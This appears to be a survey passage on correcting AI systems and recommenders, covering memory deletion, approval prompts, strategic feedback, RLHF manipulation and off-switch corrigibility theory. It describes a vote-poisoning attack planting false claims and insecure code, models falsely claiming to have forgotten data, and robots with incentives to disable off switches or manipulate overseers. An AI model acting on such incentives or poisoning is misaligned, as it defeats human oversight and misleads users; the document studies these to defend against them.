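Some platforms now let people describe in words what they want. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users can write a request that begins "Dear Algo", either in a public post or privately. A written request should remove much of the ambiguity of a dislike, but the published evidence does little to show whether these requests work as corrections. *Dear Algo* (2026) compares people's behaviour in the week before their first request with the week after it. The study had no randomly chosen control group, and people may make requests just when their interests are changing, so their behaviour might have changed anyway. The main outcome was the number of visits, which can rise whether or not the feed follows the request.

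The paper also reports a relevance check, in which human reviewers agreed that 84 of the 89 posts the system had accepted as matching a request were exact matches. The system is evidently good at finding posts that fit a request, but the check doesn't measure how much of a topic remains in the feed after someone asks for less of it. An audit could measure this by comparing cloned accounts, only half of which had made the request.

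*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that users also have a log of their past instructions, which they could edit, strengthen or weaken. This would help with relapses, because a person could see that an old instruction was still in force and decide whether to keep it. No one has yet tested the proposal with users.

### Correcting an assistant in conversation

Chat assistants have always let people explain what is wrong. Correction is difficult because the model's earlier answer stays in the conversation and is part of the input for each later reply. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that acknowledge a user's clarification but still give an answer shaped by the interpretation the user has just ruled out.

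*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested several remedies on models that answer questions about videos. In 300 conversations of seven turns each, telling the model Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore its earlier answers did not help; its accuracy was 58.0% without the instruction and 54.7% with it. Removing the earlier answers from the conversation helped about as much as having a user point out each wrong answer, and it didn't require anyone to know which answers were wrong. Someone stuck in an argument with an assistant may therefore do better to start a new chat and restate the request with the correction included. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites related research in which deleting all of an assistant's earlier turns sometimes did not reduce the quality of the conversation.

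Users often suspect an answer is wrong but can't supply the right one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), users questioned the models' answers in several ways. The GPT model kept 72–73% of its wrong first answers to answerable questions, and the wording of the challenge made almost no difference. Phi, a smaller model from Microsoft, kept 75–82%.

This resistance to correction has a benefit, because the same GPT model also kept more than 99% of its correct answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in 2023 that earlier assistants often abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it. A developer who trains a model to change its answers more readily will fix some wrong answers and lose some right ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, keeps 99% of its right answers when users question them, and corrects 28% of its wrong ones. If users question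 every answer, its accuracy rises from 80% to about 85%. If training makes it correct half of its wrong answers but keep only 90% of its right ones, its accuracy rises only to 82%, even though it would feel more open to correction.

### Corrections that should last

Tests of whether assistants keep corrections over many chats are still fairly short. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), one widely used memory test changes stored facts across at most two sessions, and another across at most three. Real users may revise the facts an assistant stores about them dozens of times over several months.

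The clearest failures occur when people ask an assistant to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested several memory systems and found that in most of them the request changed nothing. One system has no way to delete anything, so it saves the request to forget as another memory. Another compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. Mem0, which can update its memories, scored only 8.5 for carrying out requests when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The best memory system scored 52 on one type of request. Some systems deleted too much. LangMem, for example, lost facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as the user's street address.

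Users can't rely on an assistant's claim to have forgotten something. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that models could still use information after claiming to have forgotten it. Deleting the message that contained the information doesn't always remove it either, because later messages may depend on it. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy and the assistant suggests a nut-free cake, the suggestion still points to the allergy after the user's message is deleted.

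Mao and colleagues report tests of agents that save a user's dubious claims in their notes. Two rounds of requests to correct a note reduced the share of runs that relied on the claim from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent framework and from 36.5% to 30.9% in the other. A strong instruction given before the agent wrote its notes had about the same effect, with shares of 29.3% and 29.9%. The developer gave that instruction once, whereas the user had to know that the note existed and ask twice for a correction.

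An agent may store a correction correctly and still not follow it. *TellOnce* (2026) started from real cases in which programmers had corrected a coding agent, and found that agents could repeat the behaviour even when they had access to the earlier correction. The paper calls this a gap between access and compliance. Its proposed method reduced repeated violations, and agents generally performed their tasks about as well as before. Users therefore have reason to check whether an assistant follows the corrections listed in its memory.

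### Approving and interrupting agents

Users may have to correct an agent before its action takes effect. *SWE-chat* (2026) classified real sessions between programmers and coding agents and found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and carefully corrects the agent's output.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes with users' experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

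Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions among experienced users as a change of strategy, in which they stop approving every action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who approve each action can refuse it, so they have less need to interrupt. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean closer supervision. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

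Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. They did so to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they do so to correct the agent in about 3% of turns. It isn't possible to tell from the data how many of the other turns contained an error that nobody noticed.

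Approval prompts let people catch errors in advance, but people rarely do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission. That alone isn't evidence of carelessness, since a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. So the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

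Real users might look more closely than the testers, who had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to replace most approval prompts with an automatic check. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and they describe the work in terms of what the user wants. A rejected plan may just reflect a different preference, so the rates for plans and prompts don't measure the same kind of vigilance. But they suggest that people are more willing to correct an agent when it asks a few questions they can answer from their own knowledge.

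### Catching errors in finished work

People can also review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but violated one of the stated requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, 79% of their ratings of confidence in the solution were 4 or 5 out of 5.

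Programming skill helped participants fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that longer reviews would catch more defects.

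An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task where the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are very small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. If the pattern holds more widely, an agent that usually succeeds will tend to make its supervisor less alert.

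Users can fail to correct an agent's mistakes even when they can see what it is doing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft that shows users a plan, a record of each action, and screenshots. In one task from the first study, people supervised the agent as it worked out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

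The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Across the studies, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A study of 12 people could easily fail to detect a moderate gain in accuracy, but the increase in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge such displays by how much users like them.

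These weaknesses matter because companies rely heavily on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which limits how far an error can spread. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported incidents, 38 of 152 involved an agent that carried an unnoticed error into its later actions. In other incidents, people could see the problem but had no time to stop the agent, or the agent completed a consequential action without pausing for approval.

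## How users steer and game the systems that learn from them

Users who find that clicking "Not interested" has little effect may try to train the feed in other ways, such as liking songs they don't enjoy or skipping videos they do. Such strategic users give the system misleading data, often because they want it to serve them better. Others exaggerate their preferences to outweigh those of people with different tastes, and a malicious user could try to insert falsehoods into a model that everyone uses.

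### Reactions meant for the algorithm

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed data from 657 of them. In two five-minute sessions, everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so their behaviour did not affect what they heard. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it learned.

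According to the paper's summary, people who had heard about likes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those who had heard about listening time. The averages in the results, 11.7 and 6.4 songs, give a ratio of about 1.8.

Some participants may have taken the mention of likes as a request to use the buttons. But people who were told about listening time, and whose instructions didn't mention the buttons, liked or disliked about three fewer songs on average than people given no information. The researchers had also promised half of all participants personal recommendations at the end. This half liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the other half, which suggests that people put more effort into feedback when they expect to benefit.

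One result fits less well with the idea that people adapt to the algorithm to get better recommendations. If they did, information about how it worked should have mattered most to those expecting recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that people bring habits from other music services, where they already assume that likes count most.

Afterwards, participants said whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% clearly reported doing so on other platforms, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These shares are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied considerably. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Another sometimes left the room with music playing to be "purposefully unpredictable".

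Recommendation algorithms usually treat a user's reaction as depending only on the item. Suppose someone would get 1 point of enjoyment from a cat video but expects that watching it will make each of their next ten recommendations 0.2 points worse. They will skip it, and the algorithm will infer that they dislike cat videos. If the algorithm adjusted less to a single view, making each of those recommendations only 0.05 points worse, the same person would watch the video. Their taste is the same in both cases, so data collected under one algorithm can be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

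This can also lead a company that is testing a new algorithm to misread a rise in likes as a sign that people prefer the new recommendations. Cen and colleagues point out that users may like them less and be pressing the button more often to push the algorithm towards something else.

### How far ahead users have to plan

A user who skips something enjoyable gives up the enjoyment now and benefits only later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how patient users must be for skipping to be worthwhile. In this model, as in the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, users are partly impulsive. Their considered side decides whether to start an item, but their impulsive side determines how long they stay. The algorithm is designed to maximise the total time they spend.

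For example, someone wants calm music while they work but also loves a singer whose songs distract them. The singer's songs keep them listening for longer, so the algorithm prefers to play those. If the user refuses, they get nothing at that moment, but the algorithm learns what kind of listener they are and plays calm music from then on. Refusing is worthwhile if the user plans further ahead than

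r(better) / (r(better) − r(tempting))

where r is how much the user values each kind of item. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer is worth 8, the user must look more than five items ahead. A horizon of five corresponds to valuing each item 20% less than the one before it. At that rate, always accepting the singer is worth 8/0.2, or 40. Refusing once and then getting calm music is worth 0.8 × 10/0.2, which is also 40, so only a more patient user gains by refusing.

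If the singer were worth 9.5, the horizon would rise to 20 items, but at 5 it would be only two. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative, though the user also loses less by giving in. Users who aren't patient enough accept the tempting content every time, so the algorithm gets no signal to stop offering it.

This threshold applies to people whose tastes are too rare to influence the algorithm's default. If enough users would refuse the singer, the algorithm does better by offering calm music from the start.

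Shirali then adds a button that lets users signal disinterest at a small cost, such as the effort of an extra click. A user can now click the button and still accept some of the tempting content, so they give up less. The required horizon becomes

(r(better) − s × r(tempting) + c) / (r(better) − r(tempting))

Here c is the effort of the click, and s is the usual time spent on the better content divided by the time spent on the tempting content. The user can accept the tempting content in a share of cases just below s, because accepting it more often would give the algorithm a reason to keep offering it. If the singer's songs keep the user listening twice as long as calm music and the effort of a click is 1, the horizon falls from 5 items to 3.5. If they keep the user listening four times as long, it falls only to 4.5, so the button helps least with the content that is hardest to stop.

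The same calculation could apply when a user just wants a quick answer from a chatbot whose maker profits from long conversations. But the model assumes that the algorithm has accurate information about how users behave and responds perfectly to each signal, whereas the audits of YouTube and TikTok found that their feedback buttons work unevenly.

### Users who act together

Many recommenders predict one person's tastes from the behaviour of others, so users can also influence what strangers see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to affect other people's feeds. Some users organise campaigns to promote content that they believe an algorithm suppresses. On TikTok, for example, readers have encouraged one another to engage with books by marginalised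 authors.

In one model, a recommender can't learn every preference, so it relies on the strongest patterns in people's ratings. A large mainstream group produces strong patterns, but the recommender may miss a small group's tastes altogether and give its members popular items they don't want. If enough mainstream users rate a niche item highly, the small group's pattern can become strong enough for the recommender to keep. But if those mainstream users rate the item too highly, the recommender will wrongly classify them as fans and give them the wrong items too.

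Between these limits, some people get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform can also benefit, either because its recommendations are more accurate or because users interact with more content. An action that users intend as a protest may therefore give the platform little reason to change its algorithm.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on records from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books. They then trained new versions on data altered so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also engaged with ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for readers who liked those niche books improved significantly, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, though, and the simulated participants all agreed on which authors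 to promote.

A group could use the same mechanism to bury a book with bad reviews. In both cases, many accounts give ratings that don't match their owners' tastes. The campaigns differ in purpose and in whom they help or harm, but the ratings don't show these differences. A platform that removed all coordinated ratings would also remove those that helped readers with unusual tastes.

### When exaggeration pays

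Users can distort pooled feedback without coordinating. Suppose three users want an assistant's formality set at 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Honest reports give 5. If the user who wants 8 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.67, which is closer to what they want. The user who wants 2 then has a reason to report 0, which brings the average back to 5. Exaggerated reports can cancel out, but anyone who stays honest while others exaggerate loses influence.

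If the developer uses the median, the middle report, a user gains nothing by exaggerating. When the user who wants 8 reports 10, the median is still 5. That user can move it only by reporting less than 5, which pushes the result further from 8.

RLHF usually collects comparisons rather than positions on a scale, but it has a similar weakness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators disagree, standard preference learning ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes that there is plenty of data and that annotators compare every pair equally often.

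Suppose three annotators prefer reply A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to A and A to C. Everyone agrees that C is worst. The two who like B best can help it by claiming that A is even worse than C:

| Reply | Average share of comparisons won, all honest | After two annotators misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

B now ranks first, although three of the five annotators prefer A and nobody has changed their mind. An assistant that always gives the top-ranked reply will switch from A to B.

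Honest reports don't guarantee a good result either. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Ordinary preference learning would make the assistant mention these grants less, which would help most users slightly but badly hurt those who depend on the information. A low-income student who downvoted every reply competing with the one about grants would be misreporting their preferences, but many people would sympathise.

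### The price of honest reports

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In one of its examples, one annotator cares only about one feature of a reply, say detail, and another cares only about a different feature, say caution. Reply A scores 0.5 on both, while reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. If both annotators are honest, the system picks A, which has a total value of 1 against B's 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The system then picks B, which gives the first annotator 0.75 instead of 0.5 and the second nothing.

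In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But methods that completely prevent such manipulation can also give poor results. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, by which such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

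The researchers propose a compromise based on the median. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature and how uncertain that estimate is. It takes the median across annotators for each feature, then picks the policy that does best if the true values are the least favourable in the uncertain range. Annotators can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain halves when each annotator supplies four times as many comparisons.

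More annotators make the median a better substitute for the average, but they also increase the error from uncertainty. To keep that error constant when the number of annotators doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. The guarantees also require that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Independent adjustment is doubtful for language, where a more detailed reply also tends to be longer.

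*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses another strategyproof method, which picks one person at random for each question and follows their choice. People gain nothing by lying, because their answer counts only if they are picked, and then an honest answer gets them what they want.

They also find that ordinary RLHF can behave like this lottery if annotators always choose the option they prefer. This doesn't conflict with the Borda example, because the two results describe different ways of using the reward. An assistant that followed the lottery would give replies in the proportions shown in the table. The misreport would leave B as common as before and replace some A replies with C, which the two annotators like even less. Lying benefits annotators when the developer optimises so hard that the assistant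 always gives the top-ranked reply, because a small change in the ranking then changes every answer.

Real annotators are also inconsistent. Someone who mildly prefers B might choose it only 60% of the time when answering honestly, and could gain influence by choosing it every time.

The lottery, however, ignores how strongly people feel. If most people slightly prefer one option and a few desperately need the other, the lottery will usually follow the majority, and there is no limit to how much worse this can be than the best compromise. The loss may be tolerable in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it was limited in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and replies from language models.

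### Choosing who judges what

Strategyproof methods deal only with false reports, but whoever assigns the judging tasks can influence a model even if every report is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, give the example of Alice, who often considers health advice unsafe, and Bob, who is stricter about politics. If there is one health reply and one political reply to judge, giving Alice the first and Bob the second will produce more "unsafe" verdicts than the reverse. Either way, each person judges one reply and each reply gets one judge, so checking who took part would not reveal a problem.

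The researchers tested this on 48 people's recorded ratings of hazards in road videos. They used past ratings to decide who would judge which training videos, while keeping everyone's workload the same. This raised the trained model's hazard scores for new videos by 3.6 points out of 100 or lowered them by 3.5, depending on the goal. Results for the safety of chatbot replies varied much more. In one set-up, the share of replies that the model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%, but most of the other increases were between 5 and 9 percentage points, and not all were statistically clear.

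In the video task, the gap between the high-scoring and low-scoring models narrowed when the researchers made some assignments by a fixed rule that ignored past judgments. An organisation could adopt such a rule without giving anyone more work.

### Planting false claims with votes

A user can try to change what a model treats as fact, as well as its tone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the model's replies. The developer then trained the model on those votes along with ordinary feedback. The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, which has 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of the same size.

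Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% came from the attacker. After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a correct answer and a planted one, and asked it questions without suggesting any answers.

| What the attacker promoted | Chose it before training | Chose it after training | Open-ended answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | Mostly unaffected |
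| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Mostly unaffected |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% contained the flaw |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack. Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

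Guessing between two options would produce 50%, so a model that chooses the invented animal 51% of the time is choosing at close to chance. In open-ended answers about the animal or the news, the model mostly reverted to what it had learned earlier, even with up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, planted claims appeared in 16% of answers.

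Insecure code is the more worrying result, because it appeared in ordinary coding answers after only 200 poisoned examples. The code switched off a check that protects a connection from interception. The researchers suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than making it accept a new fact.

The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single votes. When the researchers switched to direct preference optimisation, they reported an effect of about 11% on the two-option questions, and the planted content appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. They call these results comparable to the main ones, but the figures are much lower. They also took the ordinary feedback from a public dataset rather than live users, and commercial systems may filter votes in ways that outsiders can't test. The study shows that such an attack is possible, but not that one person could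 change a major chatbot. Hillel and colleagues reported the weakness to major providers.

An expert who knew that a model was wrong about their field could presumably use the same kind of voting to correct it, since the method doesn't depend on the promoted claim being false. Whether the claim was true or false, the developer would see a single user repeatedly rewarding an unusual answer, and would have to check the claim itself to find out which it was.

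### Known defences

Developers who employ annotators can pay them to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can elicit truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answers. In one of them, the Bayesian truth serum, people also predict what others will say, and are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a system in which honest workers gain more influence or pay over time than those who misreport.

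These methods suit paid workers whom the developer can follow over many tasks, but ordinary users are often anonymous and unpaid. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting their feedback using known differences in performance between models. If someone regularly prefers replies from a clearly weaker model, their other votes probably deserve less weight. This should catch careless users, but an attacker could evade it by voting sensibly on everything except one subject. The approach could also penalise people who have good reasons to prefer the weaker model's style.

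A developer could also limit how many votes from one account enter the training data. This would make an attack from a single account harder, but an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit. Using a median has a similar weakness, because it resists a few extreme reports but moves if enough people report the same thing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems for systems that learn how to combine people's preferences.

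## Designs meant to keep a system open to correction

Taking the median of people's reports can protect a developer from misleading feedback, but it gives a system no incentive to accept correction. Some researchers try to design systems that better achieve their objectives by letting people stop them. Others adjust the timing of feedback, what it can alter, or who can overrule the result.

### A shared goal that only the person knows

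RLHF treats people as a source of scores and trains the policy to raise those scores. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different arrangement, now known as an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the person's reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. The robot has to infer the reward from what the person does.

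In such a game, the robot gains nothing by tricking the person into a good rating, because its payoff depends on what the person actually wants. The robot can treat a complaint or a press of the off switch as evidence about what that is.

### The off-switch game

The same researchers applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

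Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. A person who never errs will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

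The robot gains by waiting because the person's decision contains information about whether the action is good. If lightning hit the switch 40% of the time, regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot defers as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot then observes the person's behaviour until it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it defers only to people who err less than 1% of the time. Because the possible gain and loss are equal here, a robot that thinks the action is probably good will defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

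This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But suppose the robot is 99% sure when it should be only 60% sure, and the person errs 5% of the time. Waiting is really worth 5.5 and acting is worth 2. The robot calculates 9.4 for waiting and 9.8 for acting, so it acts. Its overconfidence makes mistakes more likely and stops the person from preventing them.

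The paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to wait before important actions. But in Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they also refused 3% of harmless ones, and a good action helped as much as a bad one harmed, a robot would gain by asking them only when its action was more than about 18% likely to be bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

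*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to the game, such as adding a penalty for requesting feedback or playing more than once, can remove the robot's reason to defer. In the example, a robot that is 60% sure will accept a penalty of up to 4 to consult a person who never errs, while one that is 99% sure will accept only 0.1.

A developer could make the robot less confident than the evidence warrants, but the robot would be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

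### Obeying or inferring

People can also give a robot bad orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then acts on its estimate. They proved that the best robot of the second kind does better on average unless the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, this robot eventually follows orders only when they are the best available choice.

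This assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. Suppose someone orders the middle-priced of three dishwashers because it is the quietest, but the robot considers only price. Whether it concludes that the person prefers low or high prices, one of the other two machines will look better. The robot will never carry out the order, however often the person repeats it.

In the simulations, robots that overlooked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do well. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

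They also tested a trial period in which the robot obeyed ten orders and checked, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its model was probably missing something, so the robot kept obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no lasting harm when it wasn't.

### Errors that make a system ignore the switch

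A programming error can make a robot act against a person's preferences even when it has learned them correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. An order to stop gives this robot no reason to change course, because it rates the risky action higher whatever the person wants.

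The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, so it lowers the average result by 2.5. This is more than the robot can gain in all the other cases combined. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot can decide whether to obey it.

A trial period won't catch every error either. If the software treats two different actions as the same one, the robot can predict the person's orders perfectly and then carry out the wrong action.

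Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which makes the game worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that knows about the rule may find a route on which nobody can reach the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes correctly working robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down makes it indifferent, so even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so.

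These cases are invented, so they don't show how common such errors are. But an off switch is meant for when the designers got something wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. Carey argues for a small, separate shutdown module that developers can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

### When the system has finished learning

A robot that defers to a person because the person knows more could instead learn what the person knows. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute over this problem between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which favours assistance games.

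A robot can also have reason to avoid shutdown now if it expects to learn more later. In the first example, suppose the robot could disable its switch and watch the person until it knew for certain whether the action was good before deciding. This plan would be worth 6, while waiting for the person's decision is worth 6 − 10e, so even a person who rarely errs would lose the chance to stop the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information can create this incentive.

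A robot that has learned correctly will do what people want, so nobody will need to stop it. But to learn correctly, it must consider the right goal as a possibility, and people's behaviour must distinguish that goal from the alternatives. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even perfectly rational behaviour can leave a robot unsure, because the same action may be best for two different goals. For example, someone might book a flight that is both the cheapest and the only direct one. A robot that was already 99% sure they cared only about price would still be 99% sure, even if they cared only about flying direct.

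*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that two robots learning from an imperfect supervisor lose their willingness to accept oversight as they become certain of the task. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that a system that people correct by teaching may also have an incentive to manipulate its teachers into removing restrictions. Assistance games help a system interpret corrections, but they don't guarantee that it will keep accepting them or avoid manipulating the people who give them.

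### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where each side sees only part of the situation. In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. It knows which operating system the code was written for, but only the user knows which one the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely.

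| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user can't tell whether the code is for the old system or the new one. A user with the old system should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user with the new system should agree. This plan is worth 1 on average. A better plan is for the assistant to run code for the old system without asking and ask only about code for the new one. The user can then tell from the question which code the assistant has, and the plan is worth 1.75.

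So even a perfectly rational user with the same goals as the assistant may do better if the assistant sometimes acts without permission. Giving the user more information can also make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three system versions, when the user knew only the first digit of the version number, the best plan was for the assistant to always ask. When the user knew the full number, the best plan was to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33. The number of approval requests is therefore a poor measure of how well people control an agent.

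An assistant that could tell the user everything it knew would lose nothing by always asking. But the model assumes that asking takes no time or effort and that users can use all the information, whereas real users often approve requests without checking them carefully. The model's payoffs may also leave out something people care about, such as a file they want to keep, and a user can't object on those grounds if the assistant never asks.

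### A separate reason to stop

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the system five separate objectives, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. Because of this order, no amount of success at the task can compensate for a failure to defer.

For example, suppose a robot earns 100 points for waiting and can never gain or lose more than 10 on the task. It will wait even if it is 99% sure the action is good, and even if a sign error has reversed its task scores. Nayebi proves that the design solves the single-round off-switch game in which each side sees only part of the situation, and also gives guarantees for longer interactions. The proofs assume that the system has these objectives, which training might not produce.

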